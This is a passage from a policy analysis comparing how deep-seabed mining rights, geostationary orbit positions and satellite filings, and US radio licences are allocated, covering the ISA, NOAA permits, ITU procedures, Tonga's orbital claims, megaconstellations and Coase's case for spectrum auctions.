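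That strengthened their position in the talks that led to the 1994 agreement, which removed the terms they most disliked. How much the licences contributed is unclear, because rich countries' refusal to join would have deprived the ISA's mining company of money anyway. Most of the countries in the rival system then joined the convention, and the system stopped working. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has not ratified the convention, because some Republican senators have opposed it. Lockheed Martin still holds two of the 1984 licences, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*.

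### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement gave countries in favor of mining some leverage inside the ISA. If a company intends to apply for a mining contract, its sponsoring state can ask the ISA's Council to finish the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. Without this clause, members opposed to mining could block it forever by never agreeing on the rules.

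Nauru invoked the clause in June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), the Metals Company subsidiary it sponsors. The ISA had already missed a 2020 target. It then missed Nauru's July 2023 deadline and the Council's own 2025 goal, as *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025) recounts.

The Council has repeatedly declared that nobody should mine before it adopts regulations, which is difficult to reconcile with a duty to approve applications without them. Opponents could argue that the word "consider" lets the Council refuse, or that the Council could approve a plan provisionally and forbid any work until the regulations exist. The Council has not yet had to settle the question. Nauru announced in late 2024 that NORI would apply by the end of June 2025, but by October 2026 the ISA had still not received a mining application from anyone, according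 to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by the environmental news site Mongabay.

The ISA's regulations, which delegates call the mining code, already cover exploration. In July 2026 the Council worked on a third version of the rules for commercial mining and again failed to finish them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported progress on test mining, monopolies and the meaning of "effective control". Delegates still disagreed about who should pay for environmental damage, and some doubted that anyone could put a price on harm to ecosystems that scientists barely understand. The Council asked for a draft roadmap to discuss in March 2027 but did not set a new date for adopting the rules.

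The delay has also slowed exploration. Many contractors have spent much less than they planned, and they blame the lack of mining rules.

### Calls for a moratorium

Some governments do not want the ISA to finish its mining regulations quickly. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause, up from 37 a year earlier. That number equals just over a quarter of the ISA's membership, but the convention requires consensus to adopt the regulations, so a few determined members of the 36-seat Council can delay them.

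Their main reason is that mining could cause permanent harm before anyone understands what is there. Collecting nodules removes the hard surfaces on which some animals live. The Metals Company's machine would vacuum up the nodules and pipe them to a ship, which would discharge unwanted material into the water. The resulting clouds of sediment could spread well beyond the mine. Many deep-sea species grow slowly and live a long time, so their populations might recover very slowly. Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, told the ISA in July 2025 that members were preparing rules on "a foundation of scientific uncertainty", contrary to their duty to protect the sea. His speech is in the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025).

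Mining companies reply that seabed metal would reduce the damage from mines on land and make the United States less dependent on China. Opponents answer that China's advantage lies mainly in processing metals, and new mines would not change that.

Much of the disagreement is about how much evidence a regulator needs before approving a mine. In July 2026 Vanuatu led a discussion of the difference between "best available science" and "sufficient scientific evidence". A regulator that needs only the best available science can approve a mine despite large gaps in knowledge, but one that needs sufficient evidence may have to wait. Members did not agree on which standard to use.

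Gerard Barron of The Metals Company told a congressional subcommittee that the delays were a deliberate strategy by activists, countries that mine on land and environmentally minded governments. His company had invested more than half a billion dollars in seabed mining.

### The American route

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits, including those for international waters. His order did not mention the ISA. Derrig and Hassanali report that The Metals Company appears to have lobbied for the order's paragraphs on international waters. Within days of the order, the company's American subsidiary applied for two exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The company estimated that the exploration area held 15.5 million tonnes of nickel and 2 million tonnes of cobalt.

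Under NOAA's old regulations, a company had to hold an exploration licence before it could apply for a permit to mine. NOAA removed this requirement on 21 January 2026, so companies can now apply for the licence and the permit together or one at a time. Gibson Dunn expects this to shorten the process (*US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*, 2026), but NOAA has not said by how much.

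NOAA received 1,736 individual written comments on the change, and 1,477 of them opposed it or seabed mining in general. Some objectors argued that a company should finish exploring before it asks to mine, because exploration is supposed to produce the environmental data needed to judge a proposed mine. NOAA answered that it can require a second environmental study, and that the industry knows far more than it did in the 1980s. It cited better underwater vehicles and detailed maps made by organisations working under other legal systems. The most important of those systems is the ISA's, so companies using the American route can benefit from exploration that the ISA made possible.

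The day after the rule took effect, The Metals Company announced a combined application. It had enlarged the area it hoped to mine to 65,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lithuania. NOAA published the application in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). Publication means that an application contains the required information, and it starts a 60-day public comment period. American officials had told the ISA in July that such notices were not approvals.

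On 30 September the Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company. According to the Center, the groups claim that NOAA broke the 1980 Act by withholding documents from the public, including studies of the environmental effects. The claim is about procedure, so if the groups win, NOAA might have to release the documents and repeat the consultation, but the court might not have to decide whether the United States may license mining in the Area.

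In November the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December. NOAA had not announced one by 5 December 2026.

### Claims on top of claims

Other companies have followed. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reported that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had passed NOAA's "substantial compliance" check, the step that determines a company's place in the queue. By May 2026 eight companies were seeking American permits in domestic or international waters, according to Northey (2026), in *‘Dot-com boom’?*

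Mongabay mapped the claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in October. Under American law, companies held or had applied for areas equal to about half the area that the international community had designated for mining there. Companies had filed most of the American applications in the previous year and a half, while the ISA had issued its exploration contracts over 25 years. This resembles the race that economists expect under a rule of first possession, because an early filing secures priority long before a company has to mine.

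Some of the American claims overlap with each other, and some overlap with ISA contracts. NOAA can settle disputes between American claims by filing date, but its decisions on the ISA contracts would not bind the ISA's members. Other claims cover about 80,000 square kilometres of the reserved areas. Eden Charles, the interim head of the Enterprise, told the Council that Arvid Pardo would be turning in his grave if this compromised the reserved areas. If companies mined there under American permits, developing countries would lose the sites without receiving even the small payments that The Metals Company promised its sponsors.

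### The ISA's response

The Metals Company has kept the ISA contracts of its subsidiaries NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining while applying to the United States. Greenpeace argues that these contracts help the American application because they keep rivals away from the sites and gave the company the data it used to apply.

In 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were complying with their obligations. Mondaq's *Deep Sea Mining in 2026* traces the inquiry to concern about companies using a national permit to bypass the ISA. In January 2026 the ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, wrote to 21 contractors to ask about anything that might put them in breach, including a failure to accept the ISA's control over mining. All of them replied that they had no such problem, and two said the request was unlawful.

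NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining brought a case against the ISA in May and asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. In its interim orders of 18 July, the Chamber told the ISA to follow due process and to explain its questions clearly enough for the companies to answer them. It also told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Greenpeace points out that the judges did not decide whether the ISA had violated NORI's rights or order it to extend NORI's contract.

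Two days later, the Council gave NORI a five-year extension anyway, according to the Pacific news service PINA. Several members, including France and Germany, said this would not limit what the ISA could do after the inquiry. The Council may have had little choice, since the ISA had found that NORI met the criteria for renewal, and its Legal and Technical Commission, an elected body of experts, had recommended the extension. But the extension meant that the company had not yet lost its place in the ISA by pursuing an American permit.

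Carvalho had put a proposal on the July agenda to ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the convention. Members agreed that the situation was serious, but not on whether to ask or what the questions should be. Opes Oceani, an observer organisation, objected that the item would isolate one country. Malta, which had started the seabed debate in 1967, agreed to lead further work on the questions.

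### Does common heritage bind a country that never joined?

Congress declared in 1980 that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation. A country may use that freedom as long as it shows reasonable regard for the interests of others. NOAA repeated this position in its 2026 rule. The United States accepts the convention's provisions on traditional uses of the ocean, but not its seabed-mining rules, as customary law, which binds every country whether or not it has joined a treaty.

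Carvalho holds that the ban on mining outside the convention binds all states. A spokesperson for the European Commission agreed, and China's foreign ministry said that the American order violated international law. Derrig and Hassanali find support for Carvalho's view in the United States' conduct. A country normally has to object to a new custom while it is forming to avoid being bound by it, but American officials took part in the ISA's work as observers until 2024 and did not persistently object to that work. Congress also listed a treaty giving "legal definition" to the common heritage principle among the purposes of the 1980 Act.

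But that phrase also helps the American side. If the principle still needed a definition, the United States can argue that it had no clear content outside the treaty, as the industrial countries did in the 1980s. Trump's order asked for a report on a possible international system for sharing the benefits of seabed mining, and Derrig and Hassanali suggest this could be a way to revive the argument.

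Another objection rests on the United States' signing of the 1994 agreement rather than on custom. A country that has signed a treaty must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify, and the United States has never formally announced that it won't ratify the agreement.

The critics have the stronger case, given the ISA's near-universal membership and the American record before 2025. A ruling is unlikely, though, because the United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and is outside the convention's system for settling disputes.

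The American argument has a practical weakness too. If mining is a freedom open to everyone, a Chinese company has as much right to a site as the company with NOAA's licence. In the 1980s the United States and other countries dealt with this problem by recognising each other's licences, but no other country now recognises American ones.

### What an American permit is worth

Without that recognition, The Metals Company may struggle to borrow money, hire contractors or sell its metal. Some of the businesses it needs are in countries that belong to the ISA. One is Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore company that has agreed to supply the ships and equipment. Greenpeace has published a legal opinion that the work would be unlawful. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition wants ISA members to stop their companies from taking part, and suggests that the ISA could blacklist companies that do.

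The size of this risk determines whether leaving the treaty system makes sense for a company. Suppose a mine would earn a profit of 100 before payments to governments. On the possible ISA terms that the IGF tested, governments would take about 46, leaving the company 54. Under American law it would pay 21% tax and keep 79. If *r* is the probability that the American permit turns out to be worthless, the company does better with it when

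(1 − *r*) × 79 > 54,

which means that *r* must be below about 32%.

Delay at the ISA makes the American permit more attractive. If an ISA contract came five years later, its value of 54 would shrink to about 33.5 today at a discount rate of 10%, and the company should choose the American permit as long as *r* is below about 58%. Including the ships and machines that a failed mine would leave behind would lower these limits. A permanent moratorium would reduce the value of the ISA contract to zero, so any chance of a profit under American law would be better than waiting. Countries that want a moratorium therefore need a way to penalise companies that mine without the ISA.

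Mining in a country's own waters avoids the dispute over the Area. On 19 November 2026 the US government held its first auction of offshore leases for critical minerals, covering seabed off American Samoa (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale*). One company bid $6 million, and environmental groups have vowed to stop the deal, according to Tomassoni. The Interior Department sold the leases under the law that governs the American continental shelf, and the convention also lets coastal states mine their own shelves, so the buyer needs no contract from the ISA and owes it no royalty.

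## Orbital positions: first to file, or one for every country

Companies have earned money from satellite orbits since 1965, so the rules for dividing them have faced a much harder test than those for the deep seabed. Governments have also applied two opposite rules to the same orbit. In some frequency bands, the first country to file for a position has priority. In others, every country has a reserved position, even if it can't build a satellite.

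A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, so it seems to stay still in the sky. A household dish can point at it permanently, and one satellite can reach about a third of the planet. Only one ring around the Earth allows this.

The ring is about 265,000 kilometres long, which leaves plenty of room to avoid collisions. Satellites need wider spacing because of radio interference. A dish receives signals from a cone of sky whose width in degrees is roughly

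70 × wavelength / diameter of the dish.

Satellite television often uses frequencies near 12 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 2.5 centimetres. A dish 60 centimetres wide therefore has a cone about 2.9 degrees across, and it would pick up interference from a second satellite two degrees away on the same frequency. Doubling the dish's width would halve the width of the cone, so the satellites could be closer together.

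At a spacing of two degrees, or about 1,470 kilometres, the ring has room for 180 positions. This is only a rule of thumb, because two satellites can share a position if they use different frequencies or serve distant regions. A position is useless without frequencies to transmit on, so countries claim the two together through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Companies cannot file with the ITU themselves, so a government has to file for them.

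### From a filing to a registered position

An ITU guide to its rules and a 2024 training presentation, Karina's *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, describe the main steps:

1. **Filing.** A government sends the ITU the planned position, frequencies and coverage. The date of receipt sets its place in the queue.
2. **Coordination.** The ITU publishes the plan and identifies networks that might suffer interference. Other governments have four months to comment. The newcomer then negotiates with those ahead of it, and might agree to use less power or cover a smaller area.
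3. **Bringing into use.** Within seven years of filing, the operator must place a satellite in the position, able to use the frequencies, and keep it there for 90 days in a row.
4. **Registration.** The ITU records the frequencies in its master register, and later filers have to avoid interfering with them.

Governments with earlier filings are supposed to help newcomers fit in. If talks between them fail, a newcomer can sometimes register anyway, but it must eliminate any harmful interference it causes to networks filed earlier.

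The ITU cancels filings that miss the seven-year deadline, but an operator that meets it and keeps replacing its satellites can hold a position for decades. An operator can also pass the 90-day test fairly easily with an old satellite, which could in principle validate three or four positions in a year by moving between them.

### Tonga's sixteen claims

On 23 March 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, claimed 16 positions from which satellites could link Asia, the Pacific and the United States. Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, traces the idea to Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite operator. Nilson had noticed that Intelsat was neglecting to claim positions in this fast-growing market. At the time, a government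 could file a claim for free and did not have to show that it could pay for a satellite.

A private company, Tongasat, became Tonga's exclusive agent for 50 years. The king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, soon owned 60% of it, and Nilson and another American owned 20% each. They hoped to rent out each position for $2 million a year, or $32 million a year in all.

Five members of Intelsat protested that Tonga was hoarding orbital positions so it could lease them for speculative profits. In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six and give up its other claims. It soon added three more, which made it the sixth-largest claimant in the world.

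Tonga's first important tenant was Rimsat, an American company that put cheap Russian satellites into the country's orbital positions. Rimsat had three in place by May 1994 and claimed annual revenues of $12 million. Broadcasters could rent capacity in Tonga's positions for less than half the normal price. But Rimsat went bankrupt in 1995, owing Tongasat $2.5 million, and its Russian supplier took over the two remaining satellites.

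Larger countries also tested Tonga's claims. Indonesia moved a satellite into one of the positions in 1992, and Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian signals. The two countries agreed to share the position, then quarrelled over how long the agreement lasted. In 1994 China launched Apstar 1 only one degree from a satellite in a Tongan position. Japan, which had a satellite on the other side, protested too. China moved Apstar 1 to another of Tonga's positions, and its owners began paying fees to Tonga. Tonga's filings therefore had some force even against China, although Japan's protest probably contributed to the move.

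Ordinary Tongans may have received very little. In 1998 Tongasat could not say how much it had paid the government, and the princess refused to explain how they divided the revenue. Van Fossen concludes that the venture benefited the ruling elite but contributed little to the country's development. He also argues that ITU members had become more favourable to claims by poorer countries, which helped Tonga keep its positions. If so, a private company and its owners captured most of the benefits of that favourable treatment.

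Tonga later moved an old satellite, renamed ESIAFI-1, to its position at 70 degrees east. It was supposed to provide telephone and data services, but doubters called it a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the position away, according to Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003). Tonga has since found a much larger customer in SpaceX, which filed through Tonga for a network called ESIAFI II, according to De Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*.

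### Paper satellites

Other governments also filed for satellites that nobody was likely to build, which the industry calls paper satellites. Each filing adds to the ITU's work and gives later filers another network to negotiate around. Lyall (1996), in *Paralysis by Phantom*, warned that these filings could paralyse the whole procedure. By December 1999 the backlog had reached 1,352 cases and the delay 90 weeks (Via Satellite's *Regulatory Review*, 2000). The delay later grew to 154 weeks, more than 40% of the seven years an operator has to start using a position.

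Governments tried to discourage paper satellites with disclosure rules and fees. In 1997 they began requiring "administrative due diligence", which means naming the satellite's manufacturer and launch company and giving the contract dates. This had little effect on the backlog, according to Via Satellite (2004). One reason may be that the information isn't due until the end of the seven-year period, so a government can hold its place for years without naming either company. Some people had proposed financial due diligence instead, which would have tested whether a project had funding.

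The ITU also began charging for filings received after 7 November 1998. Its staff wanted to use the fees to deter paper satellites, but member governments saw filing as a matter of sovereignty and insisted that the fees only recover costs. The fees probably made the backlog worse at first, because some governments rushed to file before the charges took effect. Via Satellite (2003) reported that the number of requests then fell markedly in 2002 and the delay dropped from 154 to 129 weeks. The ITU partly credited its own improved efficiency.

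The fees were small compared with what a position could earn. The 28 payments that were late in March 2003 totalled about $198,000, or roughly $7,000 each. If a government could rent out a position for $2 million a year, as Tongasat hoped to, a $7,000 filing would be worthwhile if the chance of finding a tenant for one year were above 0.35%. Each country also gets one free filing a year.

The deadline is harder to evade because it requires a real satellite. The ITU has refused some operators' requests for more time, according to Advanced Television's *ITU toughens up on late satellites*. But a deadline can't shorten the queue until it expires, and the backlog remains. In April 2026, Argentina complained in a contribution to the ITU's Council that the backlog was making the process unpredictable, and proposed strengthening the department that handles filings.

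### The countries under the orbit

Assigning orbital positions to the first country to file favoured countries that could use one soon. On 3 December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries objected in the Bogotá Declaration. They argued that the geostationary orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. Each claimed the arc above its own territory and said that foreign satellites needed its permission to stay there. They considered the arcs above the high seas part of the common heritage of mankind.

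The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from appropriating outer space. The equatorial countries replied that the treaty doesn't say where space begins, so the orbit might not be part of it. This argument is weak because any ordinary definition of space includes a point nearly 36,000 kilometres up. Their argument from gravity is also weak, because the gravity comes from the whole planet. Other governments rejected the claims.

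Truman's similar argument for the continental shelf suited most powerful countries because they have coasts. But neither of the leading space powers in 1976 was on the equator, and Colombia had no means of removing a satellite. Its 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the geostationary orbit as part of the country, but satellite operators don't pay it rent.

The wider complaint about fairness had more effect. Under the ITU's constitution, members must now consider the needs of developing countries and "the geographical situation of particular countries" when they share out orbits and frequencies.

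### A position for every country

In 1977 governments agreed on a plan for satellite television in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. Countries in the Americas adopted their own plan in 1983. Each country received an orbital position, a set of channels and a beam aimed at its own territory. Most countries in Europe and Africa got five channels. Several countries could share one position because they used different channels or had beams that did not overlap.

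A second plan, from 1988, covers services such as telephone and data links. It gives each country one orbital position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, again to serve its own territory. A country that joins the ITU later can request an allotment, and the ITU handles that request before any others it has not yet examined.

These national allotments have no time limit and stay in place until a country has the technology to use them, as Morozova explains in *Spectrum Management / ITU-R*. Under the 1988 plan, a government that wants to launch a satellite must first convert its allotment into a specific satellite network, which is free of charge. It then has eight years to bring the network into use. If it fails, the ITU cancels the network but returns the country's allotment.

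The reservation keeps a country's place in orbit, but it does not provide customers for a satellite there. In the 1990s a satellite could cost $100 million, or $1,000 for every person in Tonga, and one that served only Tonga would never have recovered that. The positions that Tonga claimed through the queue could together serve more than 60 countries, so someone was willing to rent them. A national allotment is much more useful to a country the size of India or Brazil.

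Rich countries made the best-known early uses of the television plans. In the United States, DirecTV started broadcasting in 1994 from a position in the 1983 plan. British Satellite Broadcasting used Britain's five channels from the 1977 plan, but its rival, Sky, had already begun broadcasting on Astra, a satellite run by a Luxembourg company outside the plan. The planners had assumed that each country would need a powerful satellite to reach small dishes, but receivers improved so much that Astra could reach small dishes with less power and carry 16 channels. The two broadcasters merged in 1990, and the new company moved to Astra. British Satellite Broadcasting's reserved position had given it fewer channels than its competitor, though it also had other problems, including high costs and late equipment.

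Governments later revised the plans to suit newer technology. In 1997 they ordered a study of whether each country outside the Americas could have about ten channels (ITU's *Orbital Positions used in BSS Replanning Studies*, 2000). At the 2000 conference they raised the standard share to ten channels in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and to twelve in most of Asia and Oceania. In 2007 they updated the technical criteria and procedures of the 1988 plan. Countries that hadn't launched anything therefore gained capacity without filing for it.

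### How operators get into the reserved bands

Other satellite networks can use the reserved frequencies before every country is ready. A government can ask to add one in the same bands, often for a commercial operator, while keeping its own allotment. Outside the Americas, such additions to the television plan can run for 15 years and may be extended for another 15.

When an operator wants to serve part of Africa from an orbital position in the television bands, the ITU calculates which countries' reserved channels might suffer interference and publishes their names. Those countries have four months to object, and the ITU treats a failure to reply as agreement. A poor country with nobody assigned to read the ITU's circulars could therefore accept interference without knowing it.

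The 1988 plan offers more protection. Silence doesn't count as agreement at first, but the applicant can ask the ITU to send a reminder. If the other government doesn't answer within 30 days, the ITU assumes it agrees. A country's consent must be explicit if the new satellite's coverage would include its territory.

These additions make good use of frequencies that might otherwise be idle for decades, but they can leave a country with a worse position than it originally received. In 2019 governments tried to repair some of the damage by giving countries with badly degraded television channels priority in applying for new ones.

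### Comparing the two rules

| | First to file | National allotments |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any government, on behalf of any operator | Every ITU member |
| What it gets | Any position, frequencies and coverage it can coordinate | A fixed position and bandwidth to cover its own territory |
| Deadline | Seven years | None until it starts converting the allotment, then eight years |
| Cost | A fee, after one free filing a year | Usually free |
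| Main problem | Early and speculative claims | Small national markets |

Decades after the feasibility date, both rules still determine who may use the orbit. The first-to-file queue produced many more working satellites than the rule giving every country a position. It let operators choose positions with large markets, and its deadline eventually removed unused claims. Tonga's filings even created some competition.

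The queue helped latecomers less. By the late 1990s, American companies and agencies owned almost half of all geostationary satellites, according to van Fossen. The queue was meant to promote efficient use, and most of the American satellites actually existed, so this was not capture in the strict sense. A late country could still get a position, but it usually had to negotiate with the operators already there.

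The allotment plans protected latecomers better, although the protection is weaker than it looks. A country can't lose its allotment by waiting, but the allotment's quality may decline. Commercial operators have gained from the idle frequencies without paying the countries that hold the reservations, which is at least partial capture. If governments could easily lease their allotments for wider coverage, more of the money might reach them, but Tonga's case shows that it might also go to a few well-connected people.

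### Large constellations in low orbit

Neither allotment plan covers low Earth orbit. Satellites there circle the planet in about 90 minutes to two hours, so an operator needs many of them to provide continuous service. Because these satellites pass over most countries, a plan cannot reserve a fixed position above each country. A plan for latecomers would have to reserve something else, such as a share of the frequencies or of the total number of satellites.

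Instead, operators file for whole constellations. This created a new version of the paper-satellite problem, because launching one satellite could secure rights for thousands. *New Space Law Created to Enable Space Innovation* (Allison, 2020) describes the deployment deadlines that governments set at the ITU's 2019 conference, as companies began to launch the first very large constellations. Operators in the main commercial bands must now deploy 10% of their satellites within two years of the end of the original seven-year period, 50% within five years and all of them within seven.

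The penalty for missing a target is mild. If a country misses the first, the ITU limits its constellation to ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit. The limit falls to twice the number in orbit at the second target, and to the number in orbit at the third. If a country files for 100,000 satellites and has launched 2,000 after nine years, its registration shrinks to 20,000. If it has 6,000 in orbit after twelve years, it can keep 12,000. A country therefore has little reason to file for a realistic number, since a larger filing preserves more options and it can give up the excess later.

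Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021 for a venture by Greg Wyler, the founder of the satellite company OneWeb. About 15,000 satellites were in orbit in January 2026, according to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026). Rwanda's first deadline is in 2028, and it has until 2030 to deploy 10% of the satellites it filed for.

China filed for about 203,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, most of them in two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 each. A newly registered national research institute is responsible for both. Rwanda's filing covered more satellites, although CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called China's the largest constellation filings on record. The filing for CTC-1 already included a coordination request, according to ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000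 satellites*. The request places CTC-1 in the queue, but doesn't mean that the ITU has approved it or that other countries have agreed to it.

Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the number of satellites is too large for a near-term deployment plan. A commentary defending China, Altagrove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency*, replies that filing is a routine step every operator must take two to seven years before launch. Both points can be true, because international rules require China to file before it launches but don't require it to file for 13 times as many satellites as there are in orbit. The filings are better evidence of the options China wants to keep open than of what it will build.

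### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX made the largest request of all on 30 January 2026, when it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company also asked for exemptions from the usual deployment deadlines and from posting a bond.

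The FCC approved the project, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, but it set deadlines. They are reported in Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and they follow the same intervals as the ITU's. If China's seven-year period for CTC-1 began at the end of December 2025, the two schedules are:

| Target | CTC-1, under ITU rules | Starmind, under its FCC licence |
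|---|---|---|
| First satellite | End of 2032 | November 2033 |
| 10% | About 9,700 by the end of 2034 | 100,000 by November 2035 |
| 50% | About 48,400 by the end of 2037 | 500,000 by November 2038 |
| 100% | 96,714 by the end of 2039 | 1 million by November 2040 |

If SpaceX only just met the third target, it would have to launch the other 500,000 satellites in two years, or about 685 a day.

The FCC has been stricter with Amazon, which had six years to launch the first half of its internet constellation (1,616 satellites by 30 July 2026), whereas SpaceX has twelve years to launch half of Starmind. When Amazon needed more time, the FCC waived the deadline but took away the constellation's spectrum priority until March 2028, as Stan (2026) reported in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*. SpaceX had opposed the extension. Removing priority is a useful middle course, because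 Amazon can keep building but can no longer make its competitors wait.

Starmind also exposes a gap in the way countries claim orbits. Its satellites will communicate mainly by laser. Lasers for such links usually operate at around 200,000 gigahertz, and the ITU regulates frequencies only up to 3,000 gigahertz. SpaceX will use radio only for backup and emergency control, without a right to protection from interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The ITU's queue rations radio frequencies, so it does little to limit a system that barely needs them, even if that system takes up much of the room in the best orbits.

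The satellites will operate 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, and many would use the constantly sunlit orbits that other data-centre companies also want. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected to the application. Concerns included interference, crowding, debris and harm to astronomy. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, and it postponed deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

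An FCC licence doesn't bind other countries. But if SpaceX fills the most useful orbits first, later operators will have to work around its satellites, whatever their own governments have filed. This would be close to first possession by launch, which favours companies with cheap rockets. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, already accounts for about two-thirds of all active satellites.

At the ITU's next conference, in 2027, delegates are due to consider how countries can get equitable access to certain higher frequencies for satellites. They will also discuss radio links on the Moon's surface and between the surface and lunar orbit, as Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) note in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*. The Moon has few transmitters so far, so governments have a chance to set the rules before demand for frequencies builds up.

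## Radio licences: hearings, lotteries and auctions

Countries coordinate radio frequencies through the ITU, but each government decides who may use them within its borders. Hazlett counts four methods the United States has tried since 1912: protecting whoever used a frequency first, comparing applicants at hearings, drawing lots, and selling to the highest bidder. Over the same period, the most valuable use of the frequencies kept changing, from ship-to-shore messages to broadcasting, mobile phones and now satellites that connect directly to phones.

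### The interference of 1926

When broadcasting began around 1920, the Commerce Department licensed stations under a 1912 law written for messages between two points. The department generally protected the station that had used a frequency first. But federal courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the law gave the department no real discretion over licences. In July 1926 Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, stopped enforcing the priority rule. Newcomers could then broadcast on occupied frequencies, and for seven months stations drowned each other out.

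Some station owners went to court. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ordered the station Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles from the frequency of WGN, the Chicago Tribune's station, which had been using it for longer. The judge treated the frequency much like land that a settler had occupied. The Radio Act, signed on 23 February 1927, stopped this line of cases from developing. It created a commission that granted licences when doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC took over the commission's work in 1934.

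Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, argues that Congress passed the Act to pre-empt the property rights that courts were starting to recognise. On his account, the Act protected established broadcasters from new rivals, who could otherwise have settled on empty frequencies, and gave politicians influence over what stations broadcast. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, recalled that commercial broadcasters had been the first to suggest a public-interest standard. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, cites Congress's decision to re-enact the whole law in 1934 as further evidence of what it intended.

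Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree with Hazlett that many lawmakers understood the property-rights option, but they think Congress rejected it because it feared that a few owners would control the most powerful political medium in the country. Hoover had told Congress in 1924 that Americans would never let radio fall into the hands of a single group. Moss and Fein also ask why politicians who only wanted influence didn't regulate every industry this way. Hazlett answers that programmes give politicians publicity, unlike most other products.

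The economist Harvey Levin later estimated that about 80% of the profits of VHF television stations came from holding a scarce licence. This looks like regulatory capture, since the law was supposed to serve the public. But the courts' approach had problems too. It would have given frequencies indefinitely to whoever happened to be broadcasting in the early 1920s, and one ruling in Illinois did not settle how it would work across state lines.

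### Coase's case for selling frequencies

In 1943 the Supreme Court justified regulating radio on the grounds that there were not enough frequencies for everyone. Ronald Coase replied in 1959 that nearly everything in an economy is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, and society settles that conflict by letting someone own the land and sell it. Coase wanted the government to define rights to frequencies and auction them, an idea the law student Leo Herzel had published in 1951.

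Coase separated how someone may use a frequency from who gets it. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, point out that officials had confused the two. The government said that selling licences would cause chaos, yet owners were already selling stations with their licences attached. Coase also thought regulators were wrong to minimise interference, because some interference is worth tolerating if the extra signals are valuable enough.

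When licences are cheap to trade, a sale can correct a bad first assignment. For example, a television station to which a frequency is worth $10 million could sell it to a phone company to which it is worth $50 million.

- If the government auctions it, the phone company wins by paying slightly more than $10 million, which goes to the public.
- If the government gives it to the station, the phone company buys it for a price between $10 million and $50 million. At $30 million, the station's owner receives $30 million for having won a free licence.
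- If the deal would cost more than $40 million to arrange, or the licence allows only television, the station keeps the frequency and society loses $40 million of value.

Coase was mainly interested in situations where bargaining is costly. He argued that regulation is costly too, because officials know less than the businesses involved and take years to decide.

Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser, two communications experts, object that radio rights are much harder to define than land rights because signals cross borders and AM signals travel different distances by day and night. Hazlett and colleagues reply that regulators face the same physical problems. The FCC dealt with them by leaving wide gaps between stations, so about 83% of local television channels carried no broadcast even after the switch to digital. Their reply shows that regulation is wasteful, but it does not prove that bargaining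 among thousands of neighbouring owners would waste less.

### Hearings and lotteries

From 1927 until the early 1980s, companies competing for a licence went through a comparative hearing, in which officials decided who would best serve the public. The winner paid nothing for the frequency. In 1976 Glen Robinson, an FCC commissioner, compared the agency's regulation of broadcasting to a wrestling match full of fake grunts and groans.

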